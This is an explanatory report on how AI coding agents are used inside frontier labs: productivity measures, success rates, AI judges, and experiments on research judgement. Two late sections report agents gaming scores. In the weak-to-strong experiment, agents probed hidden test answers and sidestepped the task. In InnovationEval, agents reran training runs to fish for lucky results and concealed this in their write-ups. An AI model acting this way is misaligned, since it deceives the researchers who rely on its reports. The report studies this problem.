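# How far AI systems can replace research and engineering staff inside AI labs

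## What work goes into building a frontier AI model?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, such as the latest version of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. Its core is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to any input. Training adjusts these numbers, first on huge amounts of text and other data (pre-training) and then on narrower examples and tasks that shape the model's behaviour (post-training). The final training run, which produces the model that customers use, follows a long period of preparation. Much of the work people do at frontier labs, the companies that train these models, goes into that preparation.

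Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out which ideas to try next. The same person often does both, and job titles don't reliably show who does which. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

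### Six phases of research work

Economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks, and their standard tool is O\*NET, a catalogue of about 1,000 occupations in the United States. O\*NET is too coarse for studying work inside AI labs. Under the occupation closest to a lab researcher, the first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the work much more finely, into more than sixty tasks in six phases.

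| Phase | What it covers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put people and computing power | Judging whether a promising post-training recipe deserves a larger trial |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning a fair comparison between two training methods |
| Build | Code and datasets | Replacing part of a model's architecture with a cheaper variant |
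| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving the model to users | Watching a training run and restoring it when something goes wrong |
| Analyse | Results of experiments, behaviour of models, outside work | Finding out why a model scored badly on a benchmark |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo of the main findings for colleagues |

Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task. A 0 means AI adds nothing, a 3 means it does large chunks of the task under close human direction, and a 5 means it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. The list of tasks came from a literature review and brainstorming, and it describes research as people do it. A lab that ran mostly on AI might not need the memo, for example, if its AI systems could pass on what they had learned in other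 ways.

The phases take very different amounts of time. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers before coding agents were in common use. Most stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but their accounts suggest that this work went quickly. Writing and debugging code took far longer, even for senior people who managed teams. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, a technique that saves computation by having a model compare each piece of text with only some of the others. Coding agents therefore helped with the part of the job that took the most time, which is one reason their effect on daily work showed so quickly.

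### One improvement, from idea to training run

Frontier labs seldom publish how a single improvement was developed, but smaller groups do, and the Muon optimizer is a good example. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training data. The usual choice has been AdamW. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, evens out each adjustment so that a few directions do not dominate it.

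*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) recounts how a project building open Portuguese-language models came to adopt the Muon optimizer. The team began with other people's results, some of them anecdotal, and had to decide whether Muon was worth a trial. That took human time and almost no computing power. Muon was easy to try because engineers can apply it to some parts of a model and keep AdamW for the others. Writing the test code also takes human time (or, today, an agent's), and only enough computing power to check that the program runs.

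Once the experiment starts, chips take over nearly all the work from people, who watch for trouble and wait. The team compared AdamW alone with a mixture of AdamW and Muon in a pilot on about 25 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Both runs followed the schedule planned for the real run, with 2,000 steps of warm-up, 9,000 at a steady rate and about 1,000 of cooling down.

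Analysis again takes mainly human time. The team measured how much the gradient, the signal that guides each adjustment, fluctuated from one step to the next. The mixture scored 0.077 and AdamW alone scored 0.191, where lower is steadier. Based on this result, the team used the mixture in its full training run, with Muon handling the attention and feed-forward weights that make up most of such a model. Somebody had to judge whether the result justified that choice, because a steadier gradient in a short pilot does not guarantee a better model after a long run.

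A lab with more money at stake would want further evidence before committing, and research gets expensive at this stage. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports tests at five model sizes, from 100 million to 4 billion parameters. Settings tuned on a small model, such as the size of each adjustment, still worked on bigger models, up to 3.7 billion parameters. Scaling up can also require changes to the method. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Liu and colleagues adapted Muon to large models by adding weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and by tuning the scale of the updates parameter by parameter. They then trained a model called Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens, well over 200 times as many as in the Portuguese pilot.

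Small tests can also mislead in the other direction. One researcher Owen interviewed pointed out that some new training methods never worked on small models and work now only because models are large, so a small experiment would have led researchers to reject them.

The process at a frontier lab is similar but has more steps. OpenAI lists designing the improvement, writing evaluations to judge it, building infrastructure to test it at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrating the successful ideas into a core training run. Failure at any step can hold up the others.

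Research compute is the computing power used for experiments, as distinct from final training runs and serving customers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest of the spending went to experiments at various scales, artificially generated training data, basic research and models that were never released. All three figures depend on assumptions about chip prices and how fully the companies used their chips. Experiments also waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs and waiting between runs, so their share of the calculations performed is probably somewhat lower than their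 share of spending.

Budgets have grown a lot since then. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, though that sum covers customers' use as well as research.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs, tests and corrects code over many steps towards a goal. A session starts when a person or another agent states the goal in ordinary language and gives the agent access to the relevant code and machines. The model then chooses an action, such as opening a file, changing some lines or running a test. Software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, including any error messages, which the model uses to choose its next action. The cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the tests pass, the agent stops without succeeding or a person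 redirects it.

Anthropic describes a case from its own operations in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude went through the running jobs and tested one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging flag triggered the crashes. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The session took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the work would normally take two to three days.

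A finished change still has to be merged into the company's shared codebase. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer, also built on Claude, checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People also review code, but agents now write so much of it that human review has become a bottleneck.

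When an AI agent's experiment shows no improvement, the idea may be bad or the agent may have implemented it badly. This makes the result harder to interpret than a software crash, which plainly shows that the program is broken. One of Owen's interviewees raised this problem in 2024, asking whether a researcher should give up on a new architecture if an agent tries it and reports failure. To decide, the researcher may have to read the code closely, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

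Agents of this kind are recent. In 2023, engineers who used AI asked a chatbot for short pieces of code and pasted them into a text editor. Anthropic released a research preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and agents of that generation could edit entire files on their own. By 2026, agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents, so one instruction from a person could start several agents. OpenAI includes these "subagents" when it counts how many agents a researcher has running at once. At Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits before Claude Code to more than 80% in May 2026.

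### Fewer people, more work, or new work

When agents take over a task, a lab can do the same work with fewer people, do more work with the same people, or do work that nobody would otherwise have done. Only the first reduces the need for staff, and the last can make the savings look much bigger than they are.

Technical support at OpenAI shows how quickly saved labor can turn into extra output. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could bring experiments that would not run. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents became good at this sort of troubleshooting, and one team stopped its sessions altogether. The team used the hours it saved to improve other systems, so OpenAI got more work from the same people. OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a new high in August 2026. That increase was not due to agents alone, since the company's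 computing power had also grown a lot.

Some of the work AI does at labs would not otherwise have happened. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. This did not save Anthropic four years of labour, because the company would never have spent four years on it. The fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time, or someone would have started on them long before. People outside engineering also take on new kinds of work. OpenAI found that over a quarter of what workers in business functions did with Codex, its coding agent, was engineering or coding.

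### Faster researchers and more researchers

Even where agents clearly add useful labour, "four times more productive" can mean different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response by an AI safety organisation to a claim about one of Anthropic's models, distinguishes two meanings. Both describe what would keep the company equally productive if the AI were taken away. The serial acceleration is how many times faster everyone would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings. The parallel acceleration is how many times more staff the company would need, with the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of the company.

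Redwood Research considers a parallel gain much less useful than a serial gain of the same size, because research contains long chains of steps in which each result determines what to do next. Suppose a project takes one researcher eight weeks, four of them on steps that must happen in order and four on work that others could share. Four researchers would need five weeks, because the ordered steps would still take four. One researcher working four times as fast would need two. The four researchers would also have to spend time coordinating and avoiding duplicate work, which this calculation leaves out. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

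Machine time is one of those parts. If the same project also includes a week-long training run that everyone must wait for, the team needs six weeks and the fast researcher needs three. Speeding up the researcher still helps more, but its relative advantage is smaller.

Coding agents supply some of each kind of labour. The session that traced the crashing jobs in two hours saved days on work that other people were waiting for, which is a serial gain. A researcher who keeps four agents busy at once has something closer to four extra colleagues, but has to instruct them all and check their work. This suits 800 separate bug fixes very well, but helps much less with an investigation in which each experiment must finish before anyone can choose the next. Redwood Research warns that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than a tenfold serial acceleration, because the person doing the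 other tenth may spend much of the day learning enough about the agents' work to tell them what to do next.

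## Which tasks do AI agents now do inside the labs, and how often do they succeed?

Most of what outsiders know about agents' work inside AI labs comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies sell the agents they measure, so they have a commercial interest in good results. Their numbers also may not hold for Google DeepMind, Meta or the leading Chinese labs. Anthropic has measured how much work agents do mainly by counting code, and OpenAI mainly by tracking how long the agents run. Neither method measures the quality of the work, so both companies also estimate how often agents succeed.

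### Lines of code at Anthropic

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's production codebase in May 2026. This figure is probably a little low, because the tracking has gaps and the lines not attributed to Claude include some generated by other programs rather than written by people. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Research produces a lot of this kind of code, such as plotting scripts for a single experiment that nobody opens again.

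A line count gives a routine test the same weight as a fix that took someone a day to find. It also leaves out the work of deciding what to build and checking the result. Claude gets credit for every line even when an engineer tells it exactly which function to write and how.

Anthropic also counts the lines of code each engineer merges per day. That number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked for longer on their own. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines measure quantity, not quality. It does not reward people for writing more lines, so they have one less reason to pad the code, but an agent may still use more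 lines than a person would for the same job.

Together, the two figures imply that most of Claude's code did not replace code that people used to write. If a typical engineer merged one unit of code a day in 2024, that engineer now merges eight, and Claude writes at least 80% of them, or 6.4 units. Engineers wrote at most one unit each in 2024, so Claude can have taken over at most one unit from them. The remaining code, at least 5.4 units, is code that nobody was writing two years earlier. This estimate is rough because one figure covers the whole codebase and the other covers a typical engineer, but the gap is too big for that to matter much.

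Some of the extra code is valuable, like the 800 bug fixes, and some presumably isn't. In October 2025 Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Anthropic's view in August 2026 was similar. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company credited Claude with a "large majority" of merged code in its risk report but did not claim that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

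Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026, though some disagree. They were judging whether another engineer could understand the code and build on it, not whether it ran.

### Agent time at OpenAI

OpenAI measures its agents' total running time in eight-hour "agent-workdays". Until June 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI was using 3.1 agent-workdays, or about 25 hours, for every workday of human labour. This is roughly equivalent to one agent running around the clock for each person at work.

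By October, the figure had risen further, to an average of 5.7 agent-workdays (nearly 46 hours) per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Over two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of four or more agents running at the same time.

The 3.1 agent-workdays reported in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) measure running time, not successful experiments or better models. The article therefore rejects reading the figure as three extra colleagues or as research going three times faster. An agent that works on a bug for six hours and fails adds six hours to the total, while a new model that did the same work in half the time would lower the total. An hour of an agent's time also has no fixed value in human hours. An agent may finish a person's day of work in ten minutes,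 or spend a day on an approach that an experienced researcher would have dropped after ten minutes.

Agents' text output has grown even faster. OpenAI found that median use in its research department, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. The increase was 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal work. These multiples show how quickly researchers took to the tools, but token counts have the same weakness as hours, because failed attempts and long-winded answers also raise the total.

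In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level in records that go back to January 2025. This is a more useful figure because experiments are closer to what a lab wants. But it counts a small test that confirms an expected result the same as an experiment that changes the plan for the next model. Researchers will probably also run more marginal experiments when agents make them easy to set up.

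### What the agents work on

OpenAI has also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, OpenAI saw growth in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

Measuring by tokens understates the role of planning. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while carrying out the project takes thousands of lines of code. Still, an agent with a serious part in planning would use tokens to read results, compare options and write up its reasons, so planning's low share of tokens suggests that researchers rarely ask agents for this kind of help.

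Agents also review much of the code that other agents write. OpenAI describes a workflow in which an engineer states a task and Codex completes it and opens a pull request (a proposal to merge a change). Codex reviews its own work, asks other agents for further reviews, responds to their comments and repeats this until all the agent reviewers approve. The change can be merged without a person reading it, and agents now do almost all of the reviewing.

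Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index meant to measure how much of the whole AI research and development process AI performs. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude must complete most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision.

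The index weights each task by the human working time it represents, so a thousand lines of routine code don't outweigh a difficult afternoon of analysis. That probably explains much of the gap between 26% of the work and more than 80% of the code. The definition of leading is also stricter, because Claude gets no credit for filling in the details of a plan that an engineer has already worked out. However, the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the rise from under 1% in six months calls for some caution.

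### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI's November 2026 report estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by task length and type. Anthropic groups its tasks by how open-ended they are, from trivial requests to problems with no clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like.

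| Lab | Tasks | Period | Success rate | Earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Would take a person 2–4 hours | October 2026 | 46% | 23% in March |
| OpenAI | Would take a person 4–8 hours | October 2026 | 35% | 13% in March |
| OpenAI | Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 79% | – |
| OpenAI | Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 25% | – |
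| Anthropic | Most open-ended problems | May 2026 | 76% | About 26% six months before |

Anthropic's 76% does not mean that Claude was far ahead of OpenAI's agents. How open-ended a problem is doesn't determine how long it takes, since an open-ended problem may take twenty minutes and a well-specified one a week. The two companies also have different codebases, staff and criteria for success.

OpenAI's success rates improved a lot in seven months, but agents working alone still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks and about two thirds of the longer ones. They do better with help. OpenAI's September report counted a task as successful even if a person had stepped in, which had happened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. If agents succeed at 60% of such tasks by this looser rule, for example, they succeed without help at less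 than 30%.

Staffing needs depend a lot on how big the interventions are. Reminding an agent to use a different dataset takes a few seconds. Working out why its results make no sense could take an hour, and the person has to understand the task well enough to notice the problem. An agent that needs one short correction in an eight-hour task has done nearly all the work, but the lab still needs the person who made the correction.

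In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". By the company's definition, an intern of this kind needs a person to direct it and handles clearly specified research tasks, some of them big enough to keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. An agent can meet that definition and still fail most day-long tasks when nobody is directing it.

### Who decides what counts as success

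There are too many sessions for people to read, so both companies use AI models to judge how often tasks succeed. OpenAI's September report used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that looks for evidence of how each task turned out. Each task's length is an estimate of how long a person would have needed to do it. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so the rates in the two reports are not directly comparable.

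OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could push the September success rates up. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 had no clear result, leaving out those 20 would give a success rate of 50%. If 15 of the 20 had actually failed, the true rate would be 45%. The omission probably did raise the rates, because a task with a clear outcome is usually one the agent could check as it worked.

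At Anthropic, a Claude model judges each session and records a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The word "clearly" makes the test fairly strict, but it also depends on users noticing mistakes. If an engineer overlooks a bug and moves on, the session contains no correction and can pass as a success. The judge might catch the bug, but it comes from the same family of models as the agent, so the two may miss the same mistakes.

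Anthropic's staff have also had to correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often for a year, even on the most complex tasks. This is some evidence of improvement that doesn't depend on a judge's overall verdict, though it too would miss errors that nobody noticed. People may also check an agent less as they come to trust it.

METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, warned that automatic tests may overstate how well agents do in practice, because code can pass every test and still fall short on formatting or general quality. Some goals, such as good documentation, are hard to test automatically. The agents METR studied are long out of date, but tests of whether code works still don't measure whether colleagues can maintain it. An AI judge can at least read the documentation, but some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report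 still complained about "AI slop", a common term for low-quality AI output.

### Why the rates can move when the agents don't

Success rates also depend on which tasks people delegate. Among OpenAI's task types, agents succeeded most often at monitoring (79%) and least often at model serving (25%). If researchers delegated equal numbers of these two types, the overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring then grew to three quarters of the total, the rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents.

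A milder version of this may have happened at OpenAI. Monitoring, which agents do well, was one of the categories that grew notably there between January and August. Researchers also learn from experience which jobs to do themselves. OpenAI cautions that such changes may have affected its results. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of the problem, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job can differ greatly in difficulty.

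Success rates can also hide progress, because people give agents harder work as they come to trust them. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and estimated the value of each task by comparing it with freelance job postings. The value of the typical task rose by about 25% over the seven months. The study covered Claude Code users in general, not Anthropic's own staff, and a more valuable task isn't always harder. But if lab researchers behave the same way, their agents could improve a lot while the success rate stays flat.

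Changes in which tasks researchers delegate seem unlikely to explain most of the recent gains. For the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks to double without better agents, researchers would have had to shift very heavily towards the easiest tasks, and the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose by an even larger factor. The success rate on open-ended problems also nearly tripled at Anthropic, a different company using a different judge. It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from better agents, and a fixed test would measure that better.

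### A test that stays the same

Anthropic runs one such test on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, measures the time and tries again. The goal and the scoring stay the same, so scores from different years are comparable.

Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

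This result does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world speed-up, because the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If engineers had already made the test program 40 times faster, Claude could have arrived at the same final program and scored only 1.3. Engineers have spent years removing waste from the code behind large training runs, so that code leaves less room for improvement. A frontier training run also spreads its calculations over a huge number of chips that have to exchange data constantly, and speeding up a small program does little to prepare an agent for that.

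The comparison with the human researcher is also limited, because it reflects only the fourfold speedup a skilled person achieves in a working day or less, and the same person might get much further in a month. The result is still impressive. In eleven months, Claude went from doing slightly worse than a skilled person does in a day to doing far better, on a task that closely resembles part of what research engineers do.

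### Why agents finish some tasks and not others

In the test, Claude can quickly measure whether a change made the program faster, and the correctness checks show whether it broke anything. An agent that can check its own work this way can make many mistakes and still make progress, because it discards the changes that fail and keeps the ones that work.

Claude had much the same advantage with the crashing training jobs at Anthropic. The engineer gave it very little to go on, but the symptom was unmistakable because a job either crashed or kept running. The crashes began with an upgrade, which narrowed the search. Claude could change one setting at a time until the crashes stopped. Testing settings by hand would have been slow and dull, which is presumably why Anthropic said the work normally takes two to three days.

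Claude could also prove that the debugging flag caused the crash by reproducing it at will and then stopping it. The jobs ran again, so the engineer did not have to follow Claude's reasoning or trust its judgement.

If the upgrade had made the trained models very slightly worse without crashing anything, Claude would have needed to train models with and without each setting. That takes time and computing power, and small differences between the models could have been due to chance. People might have disagreed about whether there was a problem. Claude would have been just as able to work through a list of settings, but it would have learned much less from each step.

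Anthropic gives the crashing jobs as an example of its most open-ended kind of task, so "open-ended" here means that nobody told Claude how to solve the problem, not that the solution was hard to check. The 76% success rate may therefore be a poor guide to how Claude does on open-ended problems whose solutions are also hard to check, such as finding out why a new training method gives disappointing results.

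OpenAI's two extremes fit this pattern fairly well. Monitoring a training run mostly means watching for known warning signs, such as an error message or a sudden jump in a measurement. When the run is healthy, the right answer is that nothing is wrong, which may also raise the success rate. Code for serving a model has to be fast, give correct answers and work with many other systems. Some faults appear only when many users send requests at once, so an agent's code can pass the tests and still be wrong.

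Agents do well at Anthropic's speed test but badly at serving code, although both involve making AI programs run efficiently. The most likely explanation is that nothing else depends on the test program, and its checks cover everything that matters for the score.

Agents also succeed more often when the task is clearly specified, for similar reasons. Anthropic compares the work to what staff do as they gain experience. A new employee is told that the export button is broken and fixes it, a more experienced one finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can now handle many tasks at the middle level, where a person sets the goal and leaves the method open. It remains much weaker at choosing the goal.

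Agents also struggle when a task depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. For example, an engineer may know that a strange-looking setting is there because removing it once caused an outage. A new agent without that information may remove the setting as part of a cleanup. A new employee could make the same mistake, but would probably hear about it from colleagues and remember it the next year.

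Labs can raise agents' success rate on a type of task without waiting for better models, by reorganising the work around the agents. OpenAI stores instructions for agents alongside the code and lets Codex use the company's standard development tools, so that it can gather context without people copying and pasting it. A lab can also write more automatic checks, or break a vague project into pieces with clear goals. These changes take human work at first, but agents can then use them repeatedly.

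So far, these methods haven't extended to the most important parts of building a model. METR investigated Anthropic's research from August to October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, AI was speeding up the work mainly by helping researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions to it entirely on its own. The researchers did report "signs of life".

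## Can AI choose research questions and judge results?

Agents that write code and run experiments may still be unable to make important contributions on their own if they lack research judgement, meaning the ability to choose which problems to study, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic says people are better at this for now. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 thought AI would automate engineering more easily than coming up with ideas.

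Several experiments from 2026 test whether AI can choose research questions and judge results. The tasks range from choosing one step in someone else's investigation to producing a finished paper from a research question.

### Picking the next step in an investigation

Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model scored badly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a moment where the researcher went in an unproductive direction before correcting course. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

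Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of these 129 moments. Claude Mythos Preview, the company's best in April 2026, did so in 64%. With a sample this small, chance alone could move either percentage by about eight points, but the improvement is more reliable than that margin suggests because both models faced the same moments.

The 64% comes from moments that Anthropic deliberately picked because the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so a sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. It therefore does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Similarly, if you took two equally good chess players and looked only at positions where one had blundered, the other would usually find a better move and look stronger.

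Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's choice was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This sample is unfair to the models for the same reason that the other is unfair to the researchers.

A fair comparison of Claude with the researchers depends on how often each kind of moment comes up, which Anthropic doesn't report. If researchers take a detour at one moment in five and choose well at the rest, Claude's win rates of 64% and 20% average out to about 29%. Claude would win half the time overall only if researchers took detours at more than two thirds of these moments. That seems unlikely, so the best model in April was probably still some way behind the researchers. This estimate is crude, because many choices are neither strong nor poor, and the 20% describes the models in general and may be too low for Mythos Preview.

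Another problem is that the judge knows the outcome. It often needs this knowledge to tell which of two plausible steps was better, but hindsight can make a reasonable choice look like a mistake. A researcher who first checks the most likely cause of a crash and finds nothing has chosen sensibly, even though the check looks like a detour afterwards. Hindsight also makes the researchers' choices at their strong moments look better than they were, because the judge knows they paid off. Some of the gap between 64% and 20% may therefore come from the judge's hindsight.

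The judge could also have favoured suggestions from other Claude models. Anthropic used the 127 strong moments to check for this, and the low score there suggests that any bias was not overwhelming. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge could see what the researcher's step led to but had to guess what the model's would have led to.

The test also covers only a small part of research judgement. People had already chosen the problem, and a poor choice of research project can waste months, compared with the hours usually lost to a wrong turn in debugging. Anthropic considers the measure relevant because daily research is largely a series of decisions about what to do next. That is reasonable, but an agent working alone also has to deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes and notice when they have made its current approach useless.

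### Nine agents with a score to raise

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents run a whole project on weak-to-strong supervision, the open AI safety problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. Researchers use this problem as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are.

They measured success by the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

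*performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)*

The teacher's score is what the weak model achieves by itself. The ceiling is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers, and the student's score is what the strong model achieves after learning with only the weak model's help. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the method has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

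The main task was predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code through a forum, and recovered 97%. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

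The comparison favours the agents in several ways. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they put in a total of about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They were tuning old methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the people's code. The agents could also submit answers for scoring without limit, which let them keep whatever happened to score well. Still, a lab would be very happy to get from 23% to 97% in five days for $18,000.

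People supplied the problem, the datasets, the scoring system and a different starting direction for each agent. The directions were vague, such as a suggestion to use interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's inner workings). But agents without them quickly settled on similar ideas, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). These agents still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had, but much less than the 97% recovered by agents with directions.

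People also had to catch the agents cheating. On a set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose that answer without using the teacher. On coding problems, the strong model was supposed to predict whether a program was correct, but agents ran the programs instead. Some agents worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tests resistant to cheating, but had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught.

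During development, Claude was also asked to write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. The agents did much worse with this list than when they developed ideas as they went along, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. This suggests that Claude was not especially good at predicting which ideas would succeed. It did well because it could test ideas quickly, as each training run took less than two hours.

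The agents' methods worked less well outside the setting where they were developed. On maths and coding problems the agents hadn't used during development, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding. The second-best method recovered 75% on maths but made the results worse on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems, the score rose by only half a point, which could easily have been chance.

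This method relied on the strong model's own preference between two replies to correct the weak teacher's mistakes. On the production data, those preferences were too slight to correct much. Wen and colleagues tried only one method and one way of asking, and they suspect that a better way of eliciting the preferences might have helped. But they also found that agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they were given. The agents' score didn't depend on whether an idea would work anywhere else, so it didn't discourage this.

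Wen and colleagues ask whether research needs taste, the sense of which ideas will work, or just a diverse set of ideas to try. Their experiment shows that diversity can largely substitute for taste when each trial takes little compute and has a clear score. It is a worse substitute when one trial takes a large share of a lab's chips for weeks. Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on benchmarks for deception and other common safety failures, so Claude again had scores to improve.

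### Reinventing a training method

Matching a successful human invention is harder than beating two people tuning old methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent a method as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. The unseen paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

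Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to beat a strong existing method, giving each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

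Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When they struggled to make progress, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. If luck typically shifts a run's score by about one point, the best of ten identical runs will beat the average by about a point and a half, even if the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both also described their methods at length without making clear how little of the work was new or useful.

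An agent's false report of success may be worse for a lab than a report that an idea didn't work. The failed idea uses up some chip time, but other people may build on the false result, so researchers have to check every result closely.

Newer models had come out and scored better by the time Epoch AI finished its write-up. Their scores are hard to interpret because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, built its method from a partial version of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye therefore think its score came mostly from memory. Recalling published papers is useful in research, but it isn't evidence that a model can invent a new method.

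The newer models' results do show that having the idea is not enough. None of the models matched the original paper, even though they seemed to know its details. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. This was a mistake, because the method does work and the agent had apparently got the details wrong. Owen's interviewee raised this problem in 2024, except that here the agent drew the wrong conclusion from its own failed attempt.

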